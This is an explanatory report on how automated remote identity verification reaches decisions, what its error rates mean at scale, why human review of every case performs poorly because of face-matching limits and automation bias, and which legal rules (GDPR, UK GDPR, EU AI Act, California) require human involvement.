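# Human oversight of automated identity verification: exceptions, appeals and system-wide performance

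## How automated identity verification reaches a decision

Identity verification establishes that an applicant is the real person they claim to be. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls it identity proofing. Banks verify identity before opening an account, public agencies before paying a benefit, and online platforms before letting someone sell or work through them. Clerks used to do most of this work with the applicant and the document in front of them. Much of it now happens on the applicant's phone, and *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) describes remote checks as a standard requirement in banking, government benefits and border control.

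A provider usually runs the identity check, and a separate relying service, which may be an agency, a bank or a platform, uses the result to grant or refuse access. The check can wrongly refuse a genuine applicant or wrongly accept an impostor or a false identity. Even a very accurate service makes many of these mistakes when it handles millions of decisions a year. Anyone responsible for such a service has to work out where people can usefully intervene, which depends on how the software reaches its decisions.

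### One application from start to finish

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (NIST SP 800-63A-4; Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps that a provider must complete. It is the standard for US federal agencies, and organisations outside government can adopt it. It uses "verification" only for the last step, in which the provider links the living person to the document, but here the word covers the whole process. The fully automated version, with the applicant at home and no employee taking part, runs roughly as follows.

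Suppose a woman applies for unemployment benefit on her phone. The app asks her to photograph her driving licence and type in any required details it does not show, such as a Social Security number. The provider uses this information to work out which one person, among everyone the service covers, she claims to be. If the photograph is too poor to read, she fails before any check of her identity begins. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of document fraud and its detection, lists skewed perspective, uneven light, motion blur and compression among the faults of phone capture. The model of phone also significantly changed error rates in an earlier round of US government tests, according to *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* in the trade publication Biometric Update.

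The software then checks the licence for the expected format and security features, looks for signs of tampering, and compares the data in the barcode with the data printed on the card. It also has to establish that a physical card was in front of the camera, since a doctored image on a screen can look just as genuine. A passport with a chip allows a stronger test, because the software can check the issuing government's digital signature on the chip's data.

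A genuine licence can carry outdated details, so the provider compares the applicant's name, date of birth and licence number with an authoritative source, such as the state motor vehicle department that issued the licence, or with another source whose data trace back to an authoritative one. A woman who changed her name when she married last month may fail this comparison even though her licence is genuine and there is nothing wrong with her photograph. Temoshok and colleagues also require a check of death records and recommend several fraud checks, including whether someone has recently moved the applicant's phone number to a new device.

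Next she takes a selfie. The software finds the portrait on the licence, crops it and compares it with the new image. A match does not establish that the person in the selfie is physically present. An impostor might hold up a printed photograph of the victim, wear a mask or play a video. Specialists call these presentation attacks. Some detection software is active, meaning that the applicant must do something such as turn her head, while passive software only analyses the image. In an injection attack, the impostor bypasses the camera and inserts forged video into the data on its way to the provider. NIST added controls against injection and deepfakes in the July 2025 revision, though Temoshok and colleagues concede that live capture and presentation attack detection will not stop every attack of this kind.

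If she passes every step, the provider reports success to the benefit agency. It also sends a notice to an address or phone number it has validated, so that the real owner of the identity may find out if someone else applied. Failing any step can end the application, so a genuine applicant's risk of being wrongly rejected grows with each one. An impostor faces the same steps but can choose a method of attack that most of them won't detect.

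### Scores and thresholds

Some of these checks give a yes-or-no result, such as whether the signature on a passport chip is valid. Face comparison produces a similarity score instead. The software converts each image into a list of numbers and measures how close the two lists are. The provider sets a threshold, and a score above it counts as a match. Document checks and tests for a live person commonly work the same way, scoring how genuine the card or the face appears.

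Scores for the same person and scores for different people overlap, which is where the errors come from. Two photographs of one woman taken eight years apart, one under a kitchen light, may score lower than photographs of two sisters. For any threshold *t*, two rates describe the result:

- False match rate: the share of comparisons between two different people that score above *t*.
- False non-match rate: the share of comparisons between two images of one person that score *t* or lower.

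Suppose scores run from 0 to 100, the threshold is 60, and our applicant scores 57. Lowering the threshold to 55 would let her through, along with every impostor who scores between 55 and 60. Raising it to 65 would stop some impostors but turn away more genuine applicants. Moving the threshold can never reduce both error rates at once, so reducing both requires better software or better images.

*A Deployment Study of Identity-Gated Drone Gesture Control* (2026) reports error rates for one system at two thresholds, although the system, a drone that had to recognise the face of its one operator, is far removed from identity verification. Raising the threshold from 0.18 to 0.55 increased wrongful rejection of the operator in flight from 7.3% to 35.1%. Image quality also mattered. With the threshold at 0.18, the rate was 0.32% on curated still photographs and 7.3% on the drone's own video, though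 the lower figure rests on only 76 pictures of the operator. A provider that chooses its threshold using clean test images risks a similar rise in wrongful rejections when applicants submit their own.

### The limits that NIST sets

SP 800-63A-4 puts a ceiling on each kind of error.

| Measure | What it counts | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate | Comparisons between two different people that the software accepts as the same person | 1 in 10,000 or better |
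| False non-match rate | Comparisons between two images of one person that the software rejects | 1 in 100 or better |
| Document false acceptance rate | Fraudulent documents that the system passes as valid | 0.1 or less (1 in 10) |
| Document false rejection rate | Genuine documents that the system rejects as invalid | 0.1 or less (1 in 10) |
| Impostor attack presentation accept rate | Impersonations in front of the camera, such as a mask or a replayed video, that the system accepts | Below 0.07 (7 in 100) |

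The document limits apply to software that inspects a photograph of a card, not to the cryptographic check of a chip. For face comparison, the provider must use one fixed threshold for everybody, and there is a separate limit on how much results may differ between demographic groups.

The document limits are far looser than the face limits. They allow software to accept one forged document in ten, but to match the faces of two different people in only one comparison in 10,000. They also allow it to reject one genuine document in ten, compared with one genuine face in a hundred. A service could meet every limit in the table and still make most of its errors outside face comparison.

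Tests of commercial products support the same conclusion. In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested document checks, face matching and attack detection separately against its own targets, in a series of trials called the Remote Identity Validation Rally. Document checks performed worst. Four of the seven products rejected too many genuine documents and five accepted too many fraudulent ones, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. One product rejected just 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of fraudulent ones. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted more than 10% of fraudulent ones. The second product needs repair, because adjusting its threshold would not help.

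Systems varied widely in how well they detected presentation attacks. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that only one of 12 passive systems met the department's threshold for attacks. That system accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. One of the six active systems stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of genuine users.

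Face matching did better. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that the department tested 16 systems with 1,632 volunteers, and that 10 met all of its thresholds. Results still varied widely. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*, three systems failed to match genuine people more than half the time, and some had trouble as early as cropping the portrait out of the document. Even so, a provider that advertises only its face-matching accuracy is probably advertising its strongest step.

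### An example service

The running example from here on is an invented service, used to show how many people these rates affect. It receives 10 million applications a year, 1% of them from impostors. Its face comparison performs exactly at the NIST limits, with a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 and a false non-match rate of 1 in 100. For now, the example leaves out every other step, and the software compares each applicant once and decides alone.

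| | Applications | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine applicants | 9,900,000 | 9,801,000 | 99,000 |
| Impostors | 100,000 | 10 | 99,990 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 9,801,010 | 198,990 |

The service wrongly refuses 99,000 people a year and wrongly accepts 10. Just under half of the 198,990 refusals fall on genuine applicants, so a refused applicant is about as likely to be genuine as to be an impostor. Raising the false non-match rate by a tenth of a percentage point would turn away another 9,900 genuine applicants a year, while doubling the false match rate would let in another 10 impostors. Both rates are already at their permitted limits, so changing the threshold to lower one would push the other over its limit.

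Ten wrong acceptances is a minimum, because the calculation assumes that impostors pick their victims at random, while real ones have good reason to look for a victim who resembles them. In the DHS trial, the median system's error rate was 11 times higher when impostors had a similar demographic background to the person they impersonated, Biometric Update reports. That multiplier would give the example service about 110 wrong acceptances. Better products make fewer errors. Shufti, one of the vendors, reported 50 false matches for its own product in 250,000 such comparisons, which would mean 20 a year here.

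A low false match rate in the face comparison does not protect against forgery. An impostor who puts his own photograph on a licence bearing the victim's details will match the portrait, because the portrait is of him. He is also a live person, and the details agree with the records, so only the document check can stop him. If one impostor in a hundred tried this at the example service, and the document check performed exactly at the NIST limit, about 100 would get through, ten times the number in the table. An impostor who instead plays a convincing video of the victim alongside the victim's real licence can be stopped only by attack detection, because the document is genuine.

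The figure of 99,000 wrong refusals is probably too low as well. A document check at the NIST limit would by itself reject 990,000 of the 9.9 million genuine applicants, if each showed one document. That is a ceiling, not a forecast, but a test of complete products found refusal rates at least that high. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024), conducted with the US General Services Administration, tested five commercial systems on 3,991 people, who used their own phones in their own surroundings. The best product refused 10.5% of genuine people and the worst refused 53.1%. At 10.5%, the example service would turn away a little over a million genuine applicants a year.

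Those refusals could arise in image capture, the document check, the test for a live person or the face match, and the study does not separate them by stage. It also leaves out people who gave up partway, who may well have struggled more than those who finished. It does not measure how much fraud each product stopped, so a product with a low refusal rate could be accurate or lax. Even so, the study is the better guide to what applicants experience, because they go through the whole process, not just the face comparison.

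The harm a refusal does depends on what the person was applying for. Fatima and colleagues list bank accounts, loans, government services and border crossings among the things that can depend on a remote check. Someone with time and transport may lose an afternoon to an in-person appointment, whereas someone waiting for a benefit may be short of rent until they can verify their identity another way. In a comment on the first draft of the revised NIST guidelines, NYU Law's Digital Welfare State Project and Temple University's iLIT warned that setting assurance levels too high makes marginalised people more likely to lose access to key services. Temoshok and colleagues require providers to prevent unsuccessful applicants from working out which of the details they entered match official records. This rule stops thieves from correcting stolen data by trial and error, but it can also keep honest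 applicants from learning what went wrong.

### Where people can oversee the process

People can exercise oversight at four places in this process. One is case review, in which a person examines a single application and either decides it or confirms the software's decision. Temoshok and colleagues recommend manual review as a supplement to the automated analysis of images and video for signs of forgery, because that analysis makes errors.

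Exceptions are cases that the standard process cannot complete, for example because the applicant has no suitable document, her name has changed, or a database is down. A person then has to establish identity another way, and NIST provides for a specially trained agent, called a trusted referee, to do this.

An applicant appeals by challenging a decision and asking for someone to review it. Appeals are part of the wider duty of redress, which also covers handling complaints, correcting errors and repairing harm. Providers under the NIST standard must offer redress for failures, delays and difficulties in verification, make it easy to find and use, and assess whether it resolves the problems people bring.

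Finally, people oversee the system as a whole. They monitor error rates and outcomes across all decisions and have the power to change or stop the software. The standard requires periodic independent tests of face-matching and attack-detection algorithms, publication of the results, and continuing checks on whether fraud controls still work. Case reviewers, trusted referees and appeal staff see one applicant at a time, so they cannot detect a rise in refusals on one model of phone, or a threshold that suited the test images but does not suit the public. Someone has to count outcomes across thousands of applications to find these problems.

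## Why a person cannot usefully check every decision

The simplest kind of oversight would be to have a person review every application before the result goes out. The example service receives 10 million applications a year, so at five minutes each, this would take about 833,000 hours. Someone who spends 1,500 hours a year reviewing can check 18,000 cases, so the service would need about 556 reviewers, plus people to train and supervise them.

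A large benefit agency could hire the 556 people needed to review every case at five minutes each, or the 111 needed at one minute each. The larger difficulty is that reviewers would have so few impostors to find. The service's face comparison wrongly accepts 10 impostors a year, so each of the 556 reviewers would see one about every 56 years. If impostors choose victims who resemble them and the number rises to 110, each reviewer would see one about every five years.

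People also get worse at spotting mismatches when mismatches are rare. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) cites laboratory work on photo-ID checks in which detection suffered when only one pair in ten was a mismatch. It also cites an estimate that 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent. At the example service, the face comparison wrongly accepts an impostor in one of every million applications.

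### How often people get faces wrong

Comparing two photographs of a stranger is much harder than recognising a friend in a bad photograph. *Face matching in a long task* reports errors on 10 to 20% of pairs, even when the photographs are sharp and were taken on the same day. *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy* reports error rates of up to 20% in ideal conditions. In an early line-up test that White, Dunn and colleagues describe, people looked for one face among ten and got 30% of the line-ups wrong, although the photographs were taken only minutes apart.

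If reviewers at the example service decided every case afresh by looking at the faces, and were wrong 10% of the time, they would refuse 990,000 genuine applicants and accept 10,000 impostors a year. The software alone refuses 99,000 genuine applicants and accepts 10 impostors.

This calculation is rough, and some of its faults exaggerate the case against human reviewers. Experimenters choose pairs of faces that look alike, because easy pairs would reveal little. The example's impostors pick their victims at random, so many would look nothing like them, and a reviewer would probably reject those at a glance. Other faults understate the case. A licence photo may be eight years old and a selfie badly lit, whereas laboratory photos are usually recent and clear. The calculation also assumes that reviewers judge independently, which they don't if they can see the software's answer.

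A test at the Sydney Passport Office comes closer to real work. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, had 34 students approach 30 passport officers at their desks and present a card number, which brought up a photograph on the officer's laptop. Half the time the photograph showed somebody else, and the officers had ten seconds to decide whether it matched. They wrongly rejected 6% of the valid photographs and wrongly accepted 14% of the false ones.

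The officers had some advantages over a reviewer of remote applications. The applicant was standing in front of them, and the valid photographs were only a few days old. The researchers also had to choose each lookalike from 17 students of the same sex, far fewer people than a real impostor can choose from. But the officers had only ten seconds, compared with the reviewer's five minutes. Their accuracy was unrelated to their length of service, which ranged from a few months to over twenty years. The researchers suggest that officers learn little from experience because they rarely find out whether they were right.

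The officers' error rates give a better estimate than a flat 10%. The last row of the table adds a more realistic arrangement, in which the software decides first and a person then checks everyone it accepted and can refuse them.

| Who decides | Genuine applicants refused | Impostors accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 99,000 | 10 |
| People alone, wrong 10% of the time | 990,000 | 10,000 |
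| People alone, at the passport officers' rates | 594,000 | 14,000 |
| Software, then a person who can overrule its acceptances, at the officers' rates | About 687,000 | 1 or 2 |

Checking every acceptance does stop impostors. It would catch eight or nine of the ten, at a cost of more than 60 years of one reviewer's work for each. It would also turn away another 588,000 genuine applicants, because 6% of 9.8 million is a very large number of people. Careful reviewers with more than ten seconds might do several times better and still refuse more than 100,000. (Checking only the refusals is a different proposal with much better odds, and it belongs with the choice of which cases to refer.)

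The table covers only faces. It excludes forged licences that a reviewer might notice, and the studies of face matching provide no basis for estimating how many a reviewer would catch.

### How the software's answer affects the reviewer

A reviewer who sees "match" on the screen before looking at the faces is no longer making an independent judgment. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's answer even when it is wrong. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews the research and describes two forms of this bias. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. In a commission error, a person follows the system's advice despite contradictory evidence. For example, an identity reviewer makes an omission error by accepting an impostor because the system raised no alert, and a commission error by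 rejecting a woman with good documents because her face score was low. According to Green, experts are prone to both errors, and the bias persists after training and explicit instructions to check the system.

Several researchers have measured how much a stated answer influences people who compare faces. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin gave 376 paid volunteers in Maryland a paper survey with 12 difficult pairs of faces. The volunteers rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from certain that it showed different people to certain that it showed the same person. One group saw only the faces. The other two groups also saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people", and the researchers told one group that the labels came from a computer and the other that they came from a human. Each pair was labelled "same" for half of these volunteers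 and "different" for the other half, so the labels did not help them find the right answer. The researchers excluded 33 people who misjudged photographs of celebrities, leaving 343 for the analysis.

| Label | Different people judged to be the same | Same person judged to be the same |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

A wrong "same" label therefore let through 25% of mismatched pairs, against 17% when the label was correct. The effect is moderate. It is also easy to misread as carelessness, and the researchers used signal detection theory to test whether the labels had distracted people from the faces. The theory treats a reviewer rather like the software, with an internal threshold of resemblance above which she calls two faces the same. Let *H* be the share of same-person pairs that she accepts, *F* the share of different-person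 pairs that she accepts, and *z* the function that converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Then:

- Sensitivity, her ability to tell the two kinds of pair apart, is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*).
- Criterion, the resemblance she demands before saying "same", is *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]. A higher value means a more sceptical reviewer.

The label changed how much resemblance the volunteers required before judging two faces to be the same. This criterion was 0.27 when the label read "different" and 0.05 when it read "same". Their sensitivity, or ability to tell faces apart, was 1.38 and 1.24 respectively, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Telling reviewers to concentrate harder is therefore unlikely to fix the problem, because a lack of concentration did not cause it.

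Labels that volunteers were told came from a human influenced them just as much as labels they were told came from a computer, even though more of them said they distrusted other people's judgement than a computer's. Automation bias in this task may be one case of a wider tendency to defer to earlier decisions. If so, a second reviewer who can see the first reviewer's verdict will also tend to defer to it.

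The labels in that experiment were right only half the time, so participants had no reason to trust them. Real software is right far more often. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) looked at what happens as trust grows, using three experiments with 30 students each. Every student judged 210 pairs, of which only 15 showed different people, to reflect how rare impostors are at passport control. In the first two experiments, the on-screen label was correct for 60% of pairs, wrong for 20% and "unresolved" for the rest.

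Fysh and Bindemann told the first group to ignore the labels, but wrong labels still reduced accuracy from 81% to 72% on same-person pairs and from 69% to 61% on different-person pairs. They told the second group that most labels were right but some were wrong, and that each pair needed a careful check, which is roughly what an employer would tell a reviewer. In that group, wrong labels reduced accuracy on different-person pairs even more, from 70% to 48%, so these students missed slightly more than half of the impostors who were wrongly labelled as a match.

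For the third group, the researchers removed all the wrong labels from the first two-thirds of the session and confirmed the right answer after each pair in the first third. When wrong labels appeared in the final third, accuracy fell by 25 percentage points on same-person pairs and 39 points on different-person pairs. The second figure is less certain because each student saw only one wrongly labelled different-person pair in that part of the session, giving 30 judgements in total. Still, the direction of the effect matches the earlier experiments. This is a problem for universal review, because reviewers have more reason to trust software that performs well and are therefore less likely to notice when it fails.

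In the second experiment, the students rejected 15% of correct "same" labels and 30% of correct "different" labels. A service that adds reviewers can therefore expect them to overturn some good decisions as well as confirm some bad ones.

### The errors that reach a reviewer

Even a reviewer who sees no label has a harder task than comparing an average pair of photographs, because the software has already rejected most impostors who look unlike their victims. The impostors it accepts by mistake tend to resemble their victims closely.

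Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested how well people catch these leftover errors. With funding from the US Department of Homeland Security, they ran four commercial face-matching algorithms on about nine million comparisons between different people and picked out the pairs that each algorithm would wrongly accept. They sorted these pairs into three bands by how strict a threshold was needed to reject them. Pairs in the loosest band would pass at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 but fail at 1 in 10,000. The middle band covered rates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, and the strictest covered 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million.

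For each algorithm, the researchers took the three highest-scoring pairs from each band and added the three lowest-scoring genuine pairs above all the bands. The 801 reviewers, who had no training in comparing faces, each judged the 12 pairs from one algorithm on an iPad. They had no time limit and did not see the software's answer.

Reviewers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the different-person pairs in the loosest band and 21% in the strictest. The study's figures for sensitivity and criterion imply about 10% in the middle band. People can therefore catch most false matches made by current commercial software, at least when the photographs are good and nobody has told them the answer. Edakoth and colleagues write at one point that detection fell by more than half at the strictest setting, but their results show that it fell from about 91% to 79%, while misses more than doubled.

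The same reviewers accepted only 67% of the genuine pairs. These were the hardest genuine pairs available, so a real service would not turn away a third of its genuine applicants. Nine of the 12 pairs showed different people, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have encouraged reviewers to answer "different". That would make them look better at catching impostors and worse at recognising genuine applicants than they would be in service. An algorithm set to a false match rate of 1 in a million would still have done better, judging all 12 pairs correctly, because the test was designed so that every genuine pair scored higher than every false one.

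Reviewers' performance also depended on the algorithm. In the strictest band, the figures imply that reviewers missed about 17% of the false matches from two of the algorithms and about 29% from the worst, although all four algorithms wrongly rejected no more than 1% of genuine pairs. Edakoth and colleagues conclude that buyers should consider both how many errors a product makes and how well people can catch them. The idea is sensible, but the evidence for ranking products is weak. Each algorithm contributed only three pairs to each band, so one pair of unusually close lookalikes could account for much of the difference.

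Their results also imply that having a person review every acceptance stops about as many random impostors as tightening the threshold enough to cut the false match rate tenfold. If a million impostors choose their victims at random, software with a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 accepts 1,000 of them. If a reviewer checks every acceptance and misses errors at the rates in the study, about 88 get through. Without a reviewer, software with a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 lets through 100, and at 1 in 100,000 it lets through 10.

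The reviewers might do somewhat better in practice, because the study used the most deceptive pairs in each band. Even so, tightening the threshold is far less of a burden than hiring hundreds of people. On these high-quality photographs, the four algorithms wrongly rejected no more than 1% of genuine pairs even at the strictest setting. A provider worried about impostors should tighten the threshold first if its product can also keep wrongful rejections that low. The example service cannot tighten its threshold because its false non-match rate is already at the limit, so it would do better to look for a more accurate product.

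Software and reviewers work together even less well when the reviewer has to choose from a list. White, Dunn and colleagues studied Australian passport staff who check for people applying under a second name. Software searches the passport database and shows the eight faces most like the applicant's, and the officer decides whether any of them is the applicant. The researchers gave this task to 24 review staff, 48 students and members of the public, and seven specialist examiners, with 18 seconds for each list. Half the lists contained an earlier photograph of the applicant.

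The review staff were right on 48.1% of lists and the untrained group on 47.6%, although the staff did about 60 such checks a day in their jobs. The specialist examiners reached 69.1%. These figures do not apply to comparing one selfie with one licence, since there are more ways to be wrong about a list, and the photographs of adults in a similar set were almost ten years apart on average. But the results were poor because a search of more than a million faces finds very good lookalikes, which a person then has to tell apart, and that problem applies to any review of software. The gap between staff and examiners shows that some people do this work much better than others, which matters for setting up case review, but seven specialists could not staff a service that needs 556.

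### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green draws on experiments like these to make an argument about the organisations that buy the software. He collected 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". He concludes that people mostly cannot do what these documents expect of them.

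Much of Green's evidence comes from outside identity verification. Judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and detained more people as a result. Explanations of how an algorithm reached its answer, which many policies recommend, did not help people use its predictions better and sometimes made them trust wrong ones. London police who checked alerts from a live face recognition system judged them to be correct at three times the true rate. Green attributes this pattern to a problem that automation researchers identified decades ago. An organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than its staff, then asks the same staff to catch the machine's mistakes, which is harder than the original job.

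Green argues that if a human check does not work but everyone believes it does, an agency can adopt software that it would otherwise have to justify or abandon. When something goes wrong, the employee who approved the result appears to be at fault. Green gives the example of a Black man in Detroit whom police arrested after a false face recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose to use such a system bear more responsibility than the detective does.

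The argument about blame applies well to identity verification. Suppose the example service employed its 556 reviewers, and one of them approved an impostor who looked convincingly like the real person after a five-minute check. Her name would be on the decision, while the provider that set the threshold and the agency that accepted that threshold could both say that a trained person had checked.

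People can catch many automated errors in some circumstances. Green himself cites a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. In the later 2026 study, the 801 reviewers caught roughly four out of five false matches at the strictest setting. A person's identity is also already a fact, unlike whether a defendant will commit another crime, so staff can look for more evidence of it by asking for another document or calling the office that issued the first. The experiments did not allow this. They show that people judge poorly from two photographs and an on-screen verdict, which is mostly what reviewers would have if they checked every case in five minutes.

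Green would keep some human oversight, but under a two-stage process he calls institutional oversight. An agency must first explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and produce evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. To do this, it must run experiments, preferably with ordinary people and then with the staff who will do the job, and continue monitoring once the system is running. The agency must then publish its justification and win approval from the public or an elected body before it can use the software. Green's models are a Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordinance that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology, and the process by which US federal agencies take public comments on new rules.

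Green judges whether an algorithm suits a decision by asking how much individual discretion the decision needs and how far rigorous testing has shown the algorithm to be trustworthy. Where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, he would leave it mainly to the algorithm, warning that too much human involvement could make the results worse. Where the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, he would have people decide alone. In the remaining cases, he would keep people in charge by default and use the algorithm only as far as research shows that it helps.

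An identity service makes decisions that fall at different places on this scheme. Comparing a clear selfie with a recent portrait needs little discretion, and good software does it well. Document checks, which did worst in the Department of Homeland Security's trials, do not yet warrant the same trust. When an applicant has a marriage certificate that explains why her name differs from the records, a person needs to weigh the evidence. A rule that a person must check every decision, or none, would be wrong for at least one of these cases.

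The most useful part of the proposal is its demand for evidence, which is easy to apply to universal review. Reviewers who check the example service's acceptances would stop about nine impostors. If the service were willing to turn away 100 genuine applicants for every impostor stopped, which is already harsh, the reviewers could wrongly refuse no more than 900 people out of 9.8 million, or about 1 in 11,000. The Sydney passport officers wrongly rejected about 1 in 17. Even with 110 lookalike impostors to find, the reviewers could wrongly refuse only about 1 genuine applicant in 1,000. An agency that had to publish a trial of its reviewers against this target would probably drop universal review.

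Public approval is harder to defend by the same standard. Green concedes that meaningful public participation in governing algorithms remains an open challenge. A city council can ask good questions about whether to use face recognition, but it has no special ability to notice that a vendor tested on clean photographs. It may also approve a long report without checking it carefully, just as a tired reviewer may approve a match. Banks and online platforms don't answer to a council, so a regulator or an independent tester would have to fill that role for them. Approval before launch also becomes outdated quickly when impostors change their methods, so much of the oversight has to come from monitoring after launch.

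### When checking everyone makes sense

Supporters of universal review can accept all these error rates and still object to letting software decide alone. Green gives some of their reasons. People tend to find algorithmic decisions less fair and less trustworthy than human ones, and some find it dehumanising to be judged by a machine. He also cites the argument that individual justice requires human judgement whenever a decision depends on ethics or context. Someone who loses her benefit may reasonably want a person to have considered her case.

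That argument is strongest for people whom the service refuses or whose circumstances need explaining, and weak for the 9.8 million whom the software accepts. Whether a selfie and a licence show the same woman is a question of fact. Once the software has matched the two photos, she gains little dignity from having a stranger study her face for five minutes, and she loses a good deal if the stranger wrongly rejects the match.

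Accountability is a more practical concern. A person can explain a decision and answer for it, whereas a similarity score of 57 provides little explanation. But a reviewer can answer only for what she controls. If she did not choose the threshold, cannot see the error rates and has a queue of cases waiting, her signature mainly protects the people who chose the threshold from blame.

A scientific argument also exists for involving people more widely. People and algorithms rely on partly different features of a face, and a person may notice a scar or a mole that the software ignores. Fysh and Bindemann cite an earlier study that came close to perfect accuracy by combining the separate judgements of humans and algorithms. This is the best evidence that human judgement can add something even to good software. The improvement depends on people not knowing the software's answer, and on a formula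 that weighs both judgements, so that one doubtful reviewer cannot refuse an applicant whom the software matched with a very high score. A service that merely asks staff to confirm results on a screen meets neither condition, and one that met both for every applicant would still have to pay for 833,000 hours.

A small service could have a person check every decision. At five minutes each, 2,000 applications a year would take 167 hours, which one employee could manage alongside other work. She could spend half an hour on a doubtful case and telephone the applicant. A smaller caseload would not make her better at comparing faces, however. At the Sydney officers' error rate, she would wrongly doubt about 119 of 1,980 genuine applicants, while the software would reject about 20. But she would have time to resolve her doubts before refusing anyone.

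NIST's standard sets three levels of identity assurance, according to how much confidence the relying service needs. The highest requires on-site verification with a trained agent attending, according to Trust Swiftly, a vendor that supplies equipment and agents for these sessions. NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* also lists both automated comparison and an agent's visual comparison of a face with a document among the accepted ways to verify an applicant. A defender of universal human review could fairly ask why a method that suits the most sensitive cases should be wrong for the rest.

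An agent in the room can handle the document, check that the applicant is not wearing a mask, and make sure that the picture comes from the camera and not from a forged video. Someone who looks at two images afterwards can do none of this, and NIST's *Identity Proofing Overview* notes that in a remote check the provider controls neither the place nor the devices. The highest level also requires biometric data to be collected, in addition to the steps required at the level below, so it does not rely on the agent's eye alone. This is wise, since the Sydney officers accepted 14% of the false photographs with the applicant standing in front of them.

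## When the law requires a person to be involved

Few laws require a person to check every identity decision. Most let software decide, sometimes under narrow conditions, and give the applicant a right to bring in a person afterwards. Someone running a service can work out which duties apply by answering three questions:

1. Does software make the decision alone, or does a person take a real part in it?
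2. Does the decision affect the applicant legally, or in a similarly significant way?
3. If software alone makes a significant decision, must a person act before it takes effect, or only when the applicant asks?

The main rules are the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the UK's version of it, the EU's AI Act and California's privacy regulations.

| Rule | Can software decide alone? | When must a person act? | Applies from |
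|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Not for significant decisions, unless an exception applies | Before the decision if no exception applies, otherwise on request | May 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Yes, with safeguards, but with tight limits on biometric data | On request, if the limits allow the decision at all | 5 February 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The article covers high-risk systems, and one-to-one face verification is not on the biometric list | While a high-risk system is in use | 2 December 2027 for the listed uses |
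| California's regulations | Yes, with notice and usually a right to opt out or appeal | On request | 1 January 2027 for existing uses |

Suppose a woman applies online for a bank account. A provider compares her selfie with her driving licence, scores the match at 57, below the threshold of 60, and reports a failure to the bank. The bank's system rejects her application within seconds, and no employee sees it.

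### The refusal under EU law

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions that software makes alone. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this was a ban or a right that people had to invoke. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022) pointed out in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* that the answer had far-reaching consequences for companies and the people affected. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, that the article is a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. The bank therefore needs a legal ground for the refusal before the woman complains.

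An automated decision can rest on one of three grounds: it is necessary for a contract with the customer, EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the customer has given explicit consent. A bank will probably try the contract ground first, but a face comparison uses biometric data, which the GDPR treats as a special category, and a contract alone does not justify an automated decision based on such data. The bank also needs the customer's explicit consent to that use, or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Laws against money laundering oblige banks to identify their customers, but that duty does not clearly authorise them to do so without human involvement.

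Consent counts only if the customer has a real choice, so a bank that relies on it should offer another way to open the account. If no legal ground for automating the decision applies, a person has to make it.

The step at which an applicant fails therefore matters. A woman whose married name does not match the records may be refused before she takes a selfie. If no biometric data contributed to her refusal, the contract ground might be enough.

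The SCHUFA case also bears on who made the decision. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA would not disclose how it weighted her data, and said that its clients made the decisions. The CJEU held that the score was itself a decision under Article 22, because the lender drew strongly on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges were concerned that if only the lender made a decision, the agency would owe the woman no explanation, and the lender could not give her one because it did not know how the agency had reached the score.

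An identity provider that reports "fail" to a bank is in a similar position to SCHUFA. If the bank refuses nearly everyone who fails, the provider's result is probably the decision, even if a bank employee signs each refusal. SCHUFA, however, was a controller, meaning an organisation that determines why and how it uses personal data. Many identity providers only process data on a client's instructions, in which case the client is the controller and is responsible for the result. The two organisations should agree which of them is the controller before the bank starts refusing people.

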